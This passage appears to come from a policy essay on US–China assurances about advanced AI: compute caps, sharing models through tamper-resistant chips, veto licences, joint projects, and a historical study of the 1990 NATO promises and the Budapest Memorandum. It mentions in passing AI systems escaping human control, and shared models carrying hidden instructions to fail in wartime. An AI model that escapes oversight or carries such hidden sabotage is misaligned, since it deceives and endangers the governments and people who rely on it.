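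Even honest companies would struggle to compare scores. Suppose a model gives a word a 25% chance. If the word is one token, the model's score is 1.39. If another company's model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, its average score per token is 0.69, although both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim reports that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look much closer to the limit. Scoring all models on the same text per character, instead of per token, would remove most of this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

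They still favour the proposal, because a flawed standard can improve and even a temporary slowdown gives more time. That is reasonable for companies that broadly trust each other's motives. But between hostile governments, a measure that depends on good faith or on auditors reading all the training code is much less useful than a count of chips.

### Whether a safety limit would calm a fear of dominance

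A low enough cap on compute and capabilities addresses both fears, because it keeps anyone from building a system that could escape human control or let one country dominate others. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to prevent loss of control, but they expect governments unworried about misalignment could support it because it would also make AI less destabilising.

A higher cap on capabilities may reassure a rival that fears loss of control but not one that fears dominance. Suppose both countries agree never to build a model too capable for engineers to supervise. If the leading state has five times as many chips, it can still run five times as many copies of the best permitted model, and a large enough workforce of expert-level AI might find a way to track submarines. A rival that fears dominance therefore also needs a limit on total computing power.

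A rival that fears dominance would also object to some of the exemptions. MIRI's draft lets its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, subject to a veto by either Washington or Beijing. A specialised system for analysing sonar recordings poses almost no risk of escaping and might not need a large training run. It would easily pass a safety test, but it could still be the kind of system Beijing fears.

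The bigger conflict is over when a limit should rise. Under OpenAI's proposal, it rises as developers get better at monitoring their models. For a rival that fears dominance, this means the leading state may go further ahead as soon as its AI becomes reliable enough to use. Such a rival would want a second condition, such as a gap of under six months between the two countries' best models, or the consent of both governments.

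MIRI's draft requires American and Chinese consent to raise the ceiling permanently. It also suggests that leaders might wait for progress on geopolitical instability and the concentration of power, as well as on alignment. This makes it a far better assurance against dominance than a limit that American companies adopt and relax among themselves. However, it requires the United States to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

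## Sharing benefits, access and control

A leading state that won't accept a low cap could keep building and offer its rival part of the result. This is called "benefit sharing", a term that covers anything from a foreign aid budget to a say in how the leading state uses its AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write mostly about poorer countries, but they also suggest that a United States with an extremely dominant position in AI might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be harder than sharing with friends.

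### Income, use, possession and decisions

A rival that fears subjugation can judge an offer by what it would still have if the leading state turned hostile.

| Offer | What the rival gets | What it keeps if the leading state turns hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Part of the profits or tax revenue from AI | Money it has already received |
| Use | Access to models on the leading state's computers | Work it has already done with them |
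| Possession | A copy of the models' weights | The copy, if it has chips to run it on |
| A share in decisions | A vote or veto over what the leading state builds or does | A veto, if the leading state can't get around it |

Sharing income from AI helps with poverty. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world output. Governments could also tax AI profits and give more foreign aid, but their record on aid is poor. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

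Even reliable payments would leave a rival vulnerable, because a state that could disarm it could also stop paying. If Washington sent Beijing 2% of American output every year, China would be richer, but it would also risk losing that money in a dispute over Taiwan. The money would make China safer only if it arrived early enough to buy defences that still worked after the shift in power, and Washington is unlikely to pay for those.

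Letting a rival use the leading models could do more for its science and medicine. Companies usually provide access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's computers, and they can cut off a customer at any time. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus, so the leading American companies were already denying access to the governments most likely to need reassurance.

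Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could come to depend on foreign models for its economy and public services, and then be threatened with losing access to them. A leading state could also restrict a technology that was spreading anyway, then present easing the restriction as a concession. It would probably want to remove the capabilities most relevant to national security from any model it shared. Sharing AI for cyber defence would ease part of the rival's fear, but software that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also be used to attack other countries' networks.

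A copy of the weights is harder to take away. But the rival would also need chips and skilled engineers, and the copy would go out of date. If AI sped up research tenfold, a six-month-old model would be as outdated as a five-year-old model is at today's pace. Unrestricted copies can also spread an unsafe system.

Giving a rival a share in decisions comes closest to addressing its fear of subjugation, because it can limit what the leading state does with its AI. Dennis and colleagues use "sharing governance" mainly to mean giving poorer countries a voice. According to a UN report they cite, 118 countries had joined none of seven recent international AI governance initiatives. Joining would let those countries object to a decision but not stop it. A rival that feared a disarming strike would need a veto that the leading state couldn't ignore.

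### What Atoms for Peace delivered

Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal for an American AI programme modelled on Atoms for Peace. President Eisenhower announced the original at the United Nations in December 1953. He promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, put some American uranium under a new international agency, and bring electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its foreign assistance, by 1962 the United States had made grants for 26 research reactors, given equipment to 19 other countries and trained hundreds of foreign students. It did much less to supply electricity. The United States and six European countries had hoped to build up to a million kilowatts of nuclear power by 1963, but by early 1961 they had received only one proposal for a plant. Nuclear power still cost more than coal, and American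 officials worried about an accident abroad. Training and visiting experts largely replaced gifts of hardware.

Recipients had to accept inspections and promise not to use the help for weapons. The United States also kept some control over the fuel. It initially leased highly enriched uranium to other countries and required them to return it after use, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004).

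American officials also looked for fuel that would be of little military use. A secret paper for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, recommended setting aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for foreign reactors, in fuel enriched to 20% or less. The paper said limited amounts of this fuel had no significance for weapons, though in theory they might be enough for one small bomb. A leading state would be taking the same approach if it removed an AI model's military capabilities before sharing it.

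Subsidised American fuel helped American reactor designs outsell foreign ones by two to one, and officials welcomed the resulting dependence because it kept buyers within the inspection system. By the early 1970s they described the assistance as "essentially moribund". Its success was part of the reason, since allies had learned enough to become competitors. Poorer countries complained that the international agency was neglecting the help they had expected in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026) explains in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that governments still dispute what the right to peaceful nuclear technology includes.

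Atoms for Peace shows that sharing technology can persuade countries to accept inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the programme with helping to win Soviet support for the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the programme mostly served countries friendly to the United States and gave them no say over the American arsenal. The Soviet Union relied on its own nuclear weapons for protection. In an AI version of the programme, China would be in the Soviet Union's position, so research grants and subsidised access would do little to make it feel safe.

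### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A state that has already won the AI race has little reason to share power, but one that isn't sure of winning might want to insure itself against losing. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them and an 80% chance of almost nothing. If the other state also dislikes risk, both can gain by agreeing on a division beforehand.

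Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example. Forethought is a research nonprofit, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each government values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A government whose chance of winning is p would give up the race for any guaranteed amount above

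10^(4p)

At even odds this is 100 units, so both governments would much prefer to take 5,000 each.

The result depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share that the leading state would accept. The "strong" column uses Forethought's assumption. In the "mild" column, the prizes are the same but a government values the square root of its resources. In the last column, it cares only about the average outcome.

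| Leading state's chance of winning | Strong dislike of risk | Mild dislike of risk | No dislike of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 26% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 81% | 90% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

Forethought finds that a leading state that strongly dislikes risk would accept an equal split unless its chance of winning was above about 92%. With a 90% chance, a state that mildly dislikes risk would want a share of at least 81%, so it would refuse even an 80–20 split. A state that didn't mind risk at all would want 90%. The rival might accept the remaining 10%, but it would then have to live alongside a state nine times as powerful.

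The strong assumption probably exaggerates governments' dislike of risk. It implies that a government with half the world's resources would be 92% as satisfied as if it owned everything, even if a hostile state owned the other half. This is plausible for medicines and consumer goods, which people can enjoy regardless of what other countries have, but less so for military power, because a state's safety depends on how much its rivals have.

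The two governments also need similar views of the odds, unless both strongly dislike risk. If Washington and Beijing each thought it had a 90% chance of winning and only mildly disliked risk, each would demand an 81% share, and no division could satisfy both. If they strongly disliked risk, each would demand only 40%, so they could still agree.

Forethought argues that waiting makes a deal less valuable on average. In its example, the two sides have even odds of winning today, but news next year will give one of them a 90% chance. If they sign today, 98% of all resources are left to divide after each side gets the minimum it would accept. After the news, only 60% would be left. Neither side knows whom the news will favour, so both should prefer to sign now. A state that is already ahead might hold out for better terms, but the other could offer it a larger share to sign early.

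The winner would still have to honour the deal after it became strong enough to take everything, which is the commitment problem again. Forethought suggests preventing either side from getting that strong. Both would grow in proportion to each other, monitor each other and retaliate against small violations before either gained a decisive lead. This arrangement would fail if one side could secretly build a decisive technology.

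Forethought also imagines the United States and China building an impartial military run by AI systems that must enforce the treaty. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to be effective would have been worth capturing. Forethought hopes a jointly designed AI system could be harder to subvert than human officers, and is more hopeful than not that some combination of mechanisms would work. But governments would need to sign while the odds were still uncertain and the mechanisms largely untested.

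Early deals could also benefit everyone else. A single autocrat who won the race could impose his values on the whole world, while two surviving powers would leave room for comparison and competition.

The main argument against these deals is that governments would be dividing up an enormous future before they understood it. They might later conclude that they had reasoned poorly, even given what they knew at the time. Forethought considers letting an AI system that the parties had agreed on cancel deals that rested on serious misjudgements, but a state that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that it had misjudged.

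Governments could also sign a deal for a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But whichever state was stronger when an AI deal expired could dictate new terms, so both might race to be the stronger one. Forethought tentatively favours early deals and considers those between great powers the most promising but also the hardest to arrange.

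### Models the leading state can't take back

If early promises aren't enough, the leading state could adopt Aarne and Petrie's design and put its models on tamper-resistant chips in the rival's data centres, where the leading state couldn't take them back. It would send encrypted weights that only those chips could unlock, perhaps charging a market price.

Both sides would have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the protective casing for the other's chips. The leading state would have good reason to make a strong casing, because it would be protecting its own models. But it shouldn't be the only one to design the processor that controls the chips, because it could hide a flaw in the processor that lets it shut the chips down.

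The rival could cheat by breaking into a device and copying the model's weights, or by reporting chips as lost and moving them to a secret site. The leading state could respond by withholding its next model, but it couldn't recover the stolen one.

The leading state could cheat by keeping its best model and sharing an older one. Chips could in principle block a new model from running until the other side had received it. Aarne and Petrie consider this difficult without a trusted third party, and expect states to rely on ordinary diplomatic pressure to enforce sharing. The shared model could also contain hidden instructions to fail in a war. The encryption that keeps the rival from copying the weights would also keep it from examining them, so the rival would have to rely on tests that might miss the sabotage.

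If the rival caught the leading state cheating, it could stop honouring its own promises and resume building frontier models. This threat would be weak if the rival had closed its laboratories in exchange for access. A careful rival would therefore keep its own programme going, which would reduce the savings from sharing and leave the leading state with a competitor.

### Vetoes over chips and training runs

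A veto would give the rival something to withhold in return. If AI chips in both countries ran on licences that both governments had to renew, Beijing could refuse to renew them when Washington seemed to be preparing to dominate China.

A state with a million chips could complete the forbidden training run from the earlier breakout example in 12 days, so a 30-day licence might expire too late to stop it. A two-day licence would expire in time, but it would also let either government shut down the other's economy within two days.

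Using different signature rules for different purposes could reduce this danger. Aarne and Petrie describe a licence that needs a signature from only one of several major states, so no government could disable another's chips alone. They also suggest permanently allowing some uses that the authorities have already approved. A treaty could apply these protections to hospitals, power grids and existing services, and require both governments' signatures only for new frontier training runs. The main difficulty would be building chips that can reliably distinguish a new training run from other work.

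The leading state could evade the veto by secretly making chips that need no licence, or by finding a flaw that lets it use its licensed chips in ways the rules forbid. The rival could then refuse to renew the leading state's other licences. This might badly damage the leading state's economy but wouldn't stop the secret project, and the leading state could shut down the rival's chips in return.

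Aarne and Petrie point out that restrictions built into chips can also slow a state's response to cheating. If a treaty relies only on inspections, a state that catches the other cheating can abandon the limits immediately. If its own chips enforce the limits, it first has to find a way to unlock them, while the other state extends its lead. An emergency release would help, but a state planning to cheat could use it too.

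The weaker state could abuse its veto by blocking every new run until it received the technology it wanted. The leading state could retaliate by refusing to approve the weaker state's runs, and then neither could start a new one. Granting the veto would be a large concession by the leading state, so it would reassure a rival far more than money or an API account.

### A single international project

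The two states could instead build the most advanced AI together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) mentions proposals for a Multinational AGI Consortium and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The "Frontier AI Collaborative" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) is a more modest proposal, mainly to buy or develop AI for people whom companies serve poorly. The 2023 paper also suggests, more speculatively, that legitimate international access to AI could reduce instability between competing states.

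A collaborative that only distributed models wouldn't stop a government from building a stronger model at home. To preserve the balance of power, the joint project would have to do all frontier development. Both countries' engineers would see how the systems worked, and both governments would have to approve new training runs and major uses. Because members would build the models together, they wouldn't need elaborate methods for proving facts about hidden ones. But inspectors would still have to check that nobody was building a frontier model elsewhere.

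The host country could cheat by seizing the project. If the only data centre were in Nevada, American soldiers could quickly take it over. If the computers were divided between the two countries, each could seize only its own part, and each could keep a copy of the model. But a leading state with more chips outside the project could still run more copies if the project broke up, so the agreement would also need to limit those chips.

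A member could also send engineers to learn from the project while running a secret laboratory at home. If the other members found out, they could suspend its access and restart their own programmes. They would be better placed than a rival that had only used finished models, because their engineers would know how to build the latest system. They might still be too late if the secret laboratory had already achieved a decisive advantage.

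Forethought suggests that countries could also make a breakup more damaging by gradually merging other functions. European Union members merged their trade policy and competition rules, and many also adopted a shared currency, partly to make war less thinkable. Both the leading state and its rival would have to depend on the project, because if only the rival needed it, the leading state would have another way to threaten the rival.

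Aarne and Petrie call a joint project "a significant political ask" but think something close to it could grow out of shared models or vetoes. That route would let each government test the other's conduct before giving up its own programme. It would also take time, and the leading state would have less reason to join if it pulled far ahead in the meantime.

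## NATO enlargement and the promises of 1990

A government deciding whether to trust an assurance about AI will remember what became of earlier ones. Russian leaders often cite the promise they say the United States made to Moscow in 1990 not to expand NATO to the east, which they say it broke once Russia was too weak to object. American officials have long replied that nobody made such a promise. The records of the main conversations are now public, and they establish most of what was said but leave room for dispute about what the speakers meant.

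### What Western leaders told Gorbachev

In early 1990 Germany was still two countries, with West Germany in NATO and East Germany in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of eastern Europe. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers lived in East Germany. The Berlin Wall had opened in November, and East Germans were about to vote in an election that would probably lead to unification. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, could obstruct unification because he had the troops and the Soviet Union still held legal rights over Germany as one of the victors of 1945.

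*The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (Kramer, 2009) describes a meeting on 26 January 1990 at which Gorbachev told his advisers that the main thing was to drag out German reunification. He expected it to take at least several years and to leave a united Germany outside NATO.

West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wanted to make unification easier for Moscow to accept. At the end of January, in a speech at Tutzing that he hadn't cleared with Chancellor Helmut Kohl, he proposed that a united Germany stay in NATO but that NATO not extend to the eastern part of the country. On 2 February he explained the idea to the American secretary of state, James Baker. According to an American cable, Genscher wanted to assure the Soviets that NATO would not extend to East Germany "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe for that matter".

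Philip Zelikow, who handled European security at the White House at the time, quotes the cable in *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (2024), by Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues. He argues that Genscher expected both alliances to dissolve, perhaps soon, into a new security system for the whole of Europe, and so wasn't planning NATO's future borders.

Baker met Gorbachev on 9 February. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), Baker says that if American troops stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". Later he asks whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, with no American forces, or one tied to NATO, with assurances that the alliance's jurisdiction would not extend eastward. He adds that Gorbachev needn't answer.

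The released American copy leaves out part of the reply. In the Soviet account, the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), Gorbachev says that a broadening of the NATO zone is "not acceptable", and Baker answers, "We agree with that." Gorbachev then calls much of Baker's thinking realistic but says it is too early to draw a conclusion. Baker's letter to Kohl supports the Soviet version. Kramer reports that Baker quoted Gorbachev's objection to extending the zone and inferred that NATO "in its current zone might be acceptable".

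The White House was already dropping the formula, because if NATO's jurisdiction stopped halfway across Germany, so would its members' duty to defend one another. Zelikow and a colleague drafted a letter from President George H. W. Bush that instead offered eastern Germany a "special military status" inside NATO, and Baker switched to the new wording as soon as he received it.

Kohl had received Bush's advice before he met Gorbachev on 10 February but kept to Genscher's position. In the National Security Archive's translation of the Soviet record, he says that NATO "should not expand its scope". In the West German record, he refers specifically to the territory of East Germany. Gorbachev didn't react to the remark in either record. Two weeks later, at Camp David, Kohl adopted Bush's position, and the two leaders announced it publicly.

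### What the treaty contained

Gorbachev held out until July. By then East Germans had voted decisively for parties that wanted fast unification, and he needed West German money. Baker had brought nine assurances to Moscow in May, including talks on smaller armies, a changed NATO and time for Soviet troops to leave. Another was a promise to settle any questions about Germany's borders before unification, which mattered most to Poland. None of the nine dealt with enlarging NATO beyond Germany. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, later recalled, "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany".

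The six governments signed the unification treaty on 12 September. Its text, in *Documents Relating to Germany's Unification* (1991), sets detailed rules for eastern Germany. Soviet troops had to leave by the end of 1994. Until they did, Germany could station only territorial units outside NATO's command there. Afterwards, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not. The treaty also left Germany free to belong to alliances. It does not mention any other country joining NATO.

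In a separate agreement, Germany promised 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion to pay for the Soviet troops' remaining stay, their journey home and new housing for them.

### What historians make of it

Kramer concludes that nobody gave Gorbachev a pledge about eastern Europe. His best evidence is that in early February the Warsaw Pact still existed, no member had proposed joining NATO, and Gorbachev assumed that the pact would survive. Hungary's foreign minister was the first to suggest closer ties with NATO, on 20 February, after Baker and Kohl had left Moscow. NATO enlargement hadn't occurred to Gorbachev, so he could hardly have asked for a promise about it.

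Kramer also writes that enlargement beyond Germany never came up in the negotiations. That may be true of the talks with Moscow, but Western officials did discuss it among themselves. The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative* (2018) notes that Genscher repeatedly mentioned Poland and Hungary to American and British diplomats in February 1990.

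The historian Mary Sarotte, in *A Broken Promise?* (2014), agrees that Gorbachev never got the West to promise to freeze NATO's borders. In her account, Bush's advisers disagreed in early February 1990 and let Gorbachev see that they did, then agreed to offer him little besides West German money. On this reading, Baker floated a proposal, Gorbachev didn't accept it, and Washington withdrew it.

In *Deal or No Deal*, Shifrinson (2016) argues that looking only at February 1990 misses most of the evidence. He finds that American officials kept giving informal assurances through the autumn, indicating that NATO would stay where it was and that Europe's new security system would include the Soviet Union. He argues that these assurances had value even though nobody signed them, because diplomats rely on informal assurances all the time. He concludes that enlargement violated the spirit of the negotiations.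 He also argues that Washington was quietly preserving its freedom to act while it talked about partnership, though he admits that it's unclear whether Soviet leaders believed the talk.

In *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, Trachtenberg (2021) also finds that the assurances covered the Warsaw Pact countries and that Russian leaders didn't simply invent their grievance. But he doesn't think the Americans meant to mislead anyone. Garey (2021) points out in *Article Review 151* that Trachtenberg also concedes there is little evidence that Gorbachev and his foreign minister took the assurances to cover all of eastern Europe.

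These historians disagree less than their articles' titles suggest. None of them claims that the two sides made a formal deal against enlargement. Sarotte's account fits the February records best, because Baker asked a question and Gorbachev put off answering it. Shifrinson argues persuasively that Moscow heard a broader message about being included, but some later statements described current policy rather than future conduct. In mid-1991, for example, NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told visiting Russians that he and 13 of the 16 members opposed expansion, though opinions later changed.

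Gorbachev gave different accounts. Washington Monthly's *How America's Broken Promises May Lead to a New Cold War* (2022) reports that several years after eastern European countries began joining NATO, he told the policy analyst Susan Eisenhower that he had been "swindled" and would not have agreed to German unification had he known. In 2014 he told an interviewer that NATO expansion "was not discussed at all" in 1990, though in the same interview he said it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received. He may have believed both accounts. He also had a reason to give each, since the first let him blame the West for the outcome and the second let him answer the charge that he forgot to get a promise in writing.

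### What Yeltsin heard

By 1993 the Soviet Union had dissolved, Boris Yeltsin was president of Russia, and Bill Clinton had replaced Bush. In Warsaw that August, Yeltsin acknowledged that countries could choose their own alliances, a right the Soviet Union had accepted in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In September he wrote to Clinton that the spirit of the German treaty ruled out expanding NATO eastward.

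Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, visited Yeltsin on 22 October to explain the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to every European country. Yeltsin understood that it would replace enlargement and answered, "this is genius!" At the end, Christopher mentioned that Washington would consider membership "as a longer term eventuality". Christopher later suggested that Yeltsin had misunderstood, perhaps because Yeltsin was drunk. The National Security Archive disagrees, because the American cable shows that Christopher stressed a partnership for everyone rather than new members for NATO. Some State Department officials had already drawn up a timetable for admitting new members, with Russia in the 2005 group.

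James Goldgeier argues in War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken* that the misunderstandings of the Clinton years soured relations more than those of 1990. The sequence of events supports him. The last Russian troops left Germany in August 1994. That December, Yeltsin warned of a "cold peace" at a summit in Budapest. The National Security Archive (2021) attributes his outburst partly to Clinton's attempt to expand NATO and be Russia's partner at the same time. Later that month, a small meeting at the White House settled the American debate in favour of enlargement. In May 1995 Clinton refused to slow enlargement but agreed to wait until after both countries' presidential elections in 1996.

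In March 1997 Yeltsin asked Clinton for a private understanding that NATO would never admit former Soviet republics, especially Ukraine. Clinton refused, partly because he thought a secret promise would leak. Yeltsin still called enlargement a "mistake", and Clinton assured him that NATO would "not be a threat to Russia" (bne IntelliNews, *Clinton promised Yeltsin Nato expansion "no threat", newly declassified documents show*, 2024).

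Two months later the two sides signed the NATO-Russia Founding Act, which set up a council for consultation but gave Russia no veto over NATO's decisions. NATO members declared that they had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons in the new member states. They also said that, in the current and foreseeable security environment, they would rely on reinforcements instead of permanently stationing substantial combat forces there. The Act was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it didn't define "substantial". After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO sent multinational battlegroups to Poland and the Baltic states but rotated the troops, and said it was still keeping its commitment.

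### From the first new members to the demands of 2021

The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, followed in 2004. They had asked to join, mostly because they feared Russia. The Polish president Lech Wałęsa told Clinton in 1994 that when Russia signed agreements, "one hand held a pen; the other a grenade". Baker had no right to give away other countries' freedom to choose an alliance, whatever he said to Gorbachev. At most he could have promised how the United States would vote on their applications.

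Vladimir Putin seems to have taken years to adopt the complaint. Just Security's *A NATO Promise Not to Enlarge*, by a former American official who travelled with Baker in 1990, finds that Putin first publicly accused the West in 2007 of breaking its assurances. In 2002 he had said that Ukraine's relationship with NATO was a matter for Ukraine and NATO. This weakens the claim that every Russian leader knew of a promise and felt cheated of it. It doesn't show that Russian resentment was invented, because Yeltsin objected to enlargement early and repeatedly.

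In 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members but gave them no date and no protection in the meantime. Chatham House calls this assurance ill-advised, since neither country had a real prospect of joining without Moscow's consent. The declaration alarmed Russia without making the two countries safer, and Russia invaded Georgia that August.

On 17 December 2021, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Moscow published two draft treaties. The drafts would have required NATO to rule out further enlargement, including to Ukraine. They would also have required the countries that were members on 27 May 1997, the day the Founding Act was signed, to withdraw any forces they had since sent to the rest of Europe. Russia said it would otherwise respond by "military-technical means", a phrase that The Nation (2024) quotes in an article sympathetic to Russia's complaint.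 Putin said he wanted legal guarantees because the West had broken its spoken ones, but added that even legal guarantees might not be reliable, since the United States easily left treaties that no longer suited it. Washington and its allies refused to rule out further enlargement but offered talks on missiles and exercises. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

The assurances of 1990 don't justify that war and do little to explain it. Ukraine took no part in the talks on Germany. In July 1990 it did declare its intention to stay outside military blocs, which The Nation treats as a promise not to join NATO. But when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian law ruled out joining any military alliance. John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, writes that Moscow was already backing separatists in Georgia and Moldova in the early 1990s, well before any serious public discussion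 of which countries NATO might admit (Herbst and colleagues). Zelikow, who thinks enlargement strained relations with Russia unnecessarily, says NATO's war over Kosovo and Russia's economic collapse did much more damage.

### Why the spoken assurance was so easy to lose

Baker and Gorbachev used several terms for what would not move east, including NATO's "jurisdiction", its forces and its "zone". A promise about forces would have allowed NATO to admit Poland if it kept foreign troops out, while even eastern Germany's membership would have broken a promise about jurisdiction. A lawyer drafting a treaty would have had to choose one term, and would probably have asked whether "east" included countries other than Germany. The Soviet side could then have insisted on an answer or learned that it would not get one.

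Six years after the 1990 conversations, the Russian and American governments still did not agree on a record of them. In January 1996 Russia's new foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, compiled a list of Western assurances. A Russian list of this kind, in the National Security Archive's translation, states that the treaty settled the matter of foreign troops in eastern Germany but that Baker had been talking about "something greater". In February 1996 the State Department sent its European embassies a rebuttal. It described one of Genscher's comments as covering only East Germany, but cables from 1990 showed otherwise.

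Clinton's advisers hadn't taken part in the 1990 talks and didn't think the remarks made there bound them. They had little reason to think so, since Bush's team had dropped Baker's formula within days. This is an ordinary example of the type-shift problem, in which a new government has different aims from the one that gave the assurance. The new government doesn't have to be more aggressive. Clinton's officials thought they were helping democracies, and some of them expected Russia to join NATO eventually.

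The Soviet Union was also losing the means to enforce a promise. In February 1990 Gorbachev could still refuse to let Germany unite on Western terms, but by the autumn he had given up that power. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and by the time Washington settled on enlargement, Russia had brought its troops home and depended on foreign loans. Clinton listened to Yeltsin's objections and delayed enlargement for his sake, but Yeltsin couldn't stop him. This is the commitment problem again, and clearer wording would not have removed it.

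### Ukraine had its promise in writing

Gorbachev perhaps should have insisted on a signed promise, as the title of Shifrinson's 2014 essay, "Put It in Writing", suggests. Much of what the parties did write down in 1990 has lasted. Germany paid the money it had promised, the Soviet troops left, and no foreign combat troops have been stationed in eastern Germany. In 2024 Russia and Germany disagreed over how the written rule on foreign troops applied to a naval headquarters in Rostock. Russia complained that the headquarters broke the rule because it had officers from several NATO countries, and Germany replied that the headquarters was its own.

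But Ukraine had a written assurance, and it failed. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, although Moscow kept the codes to launch them. Ukraine agreed to give them up. On 5 December 1994, at the same Budapest summit where Yeltsin complained about NATO, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They pledged to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

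The Americans had insisted on the word "assurances", because "guarantees" might have suggested a duty to fight. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories would go to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996.

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, but Russia didn't take part. Putin disputed that Russia was still bound by what it had signed, arguing that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing.

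In 1997 Russia and Ukraine also signed a treaty of friendship in which they recognised each other's borders. Both parliaments ratified it, and Russia broke it too, which suggests that the memorandum might have failed even if it had been a formal treaty.

| Promise | Form | What a cheat would have risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO would not move east (February 1990) | Spoken | Soviet consent to German unification, until Gorbachev gave it | Washington dropped it within days |
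| No foreign troops based in eastern Germany (1990) | Treaty | An obvious breach for little military gain | Largely kept |
| German money while Soviet troops withdrew (1990) | Signed agreement | The other side could stop doing its part | Both sides delivered |
| Respect for Ukraine's borders (1994) | Signed memorandum | Protests and sanctions, but nobody had to fight | Russia broke it |

Writing a promise down makes it clear what would break it and gives later governments a text to work from, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep it. Germany's payments for the Soviet withdrawal are the best example here of an enforceable promise, because each side was delivering something the other still wanted. Ukraine, by contrast, handed over its warheads within two years and then had nothing left to withhold.

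### How far this applies to superintelligence

Kramer, Shifrinson and the other historians were writing about Europe and did not make the comparison with AI. The two cases are most alike in timing. Gorbachev put off the details because he thought unification would take years, but he lost most of his leverage in five months. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts expect no sudden moment of strategic disadvantage in AI. If they are wrong, Beijing could also put off the important terms and then lack the leverage to insist on them.

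The scope of an AI promise could also go out of date as quickly as Baker's did. His formula assumed that the Warsaw Pact would continue to exist. An American promise not to use AI against China's missile submarines would assume that China's safety still depended on them. The two governments could instead agree on an outcome to avoid, such as the loss of China's ability to retaliate, and on a duty to consult before deploying anything that might cause it. The Budapest Memorandum shows that a duty to consult is weak by itself, but it would at least cover inventions that nobody foresaw at signing.

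Beijing would also need to know whether the person giving an assurance spoke for the US government. Baker repeated a foreign minister's idea that neither the chancellor nor the president had approved, and Gorbachev couldn't tell that it was about to be withdrawn. An assurance from an AI company's chief executive, or from one member of the cabinet, could mislead China in the same way. According to one report, Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails in Shenzhen. If they did, their officials should agree on a written text while both leaders still remember the conversation.

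The United States might promise China not to share its most capable AI systems with Taiwan or Japan, but those governments would have good reason to want them, much as Poland wanted to join NATO. Such a promise would likely look like a betrayal to Taiwan and Japan if the United States kept it, and to China if it didn't.

In other ways, the 1990 precedent understates the risk to a rival in AI. NATO took nine years to admit its first former Warsaw Pact members other than East Germany, and it did so in public, so Russia could object to each step and demand something in return. Throughout, Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States. It lost influence, but its survival never depended on Clinton's word. A state that developed superintelligence might gain its advantage in months and in secret, and a rival that had trusted its promise might have no way to respond.

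Russia also recovered enough to act on its resentment. A leading state that expects to live alongside strong rivals for decades therefore has a reason to avoid ambiguous promises, but this reason does not apply if it expects a decisive strategic advantage.

Unlike the Soviet Union in 1990, China in 2026 isn't short of money or about to fall apart, so it can hold out for an exchange in stages, like Germany's payments for Soviet troop withdrawals. But that exchange was over by 1994, when each side had what it wanted. A promise not to exploit superintelligence would have to hold for as long as the American advantage lasted, and China would need something to withhold from the United States for that whole time.

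## Whether the threats stop once the concession is made

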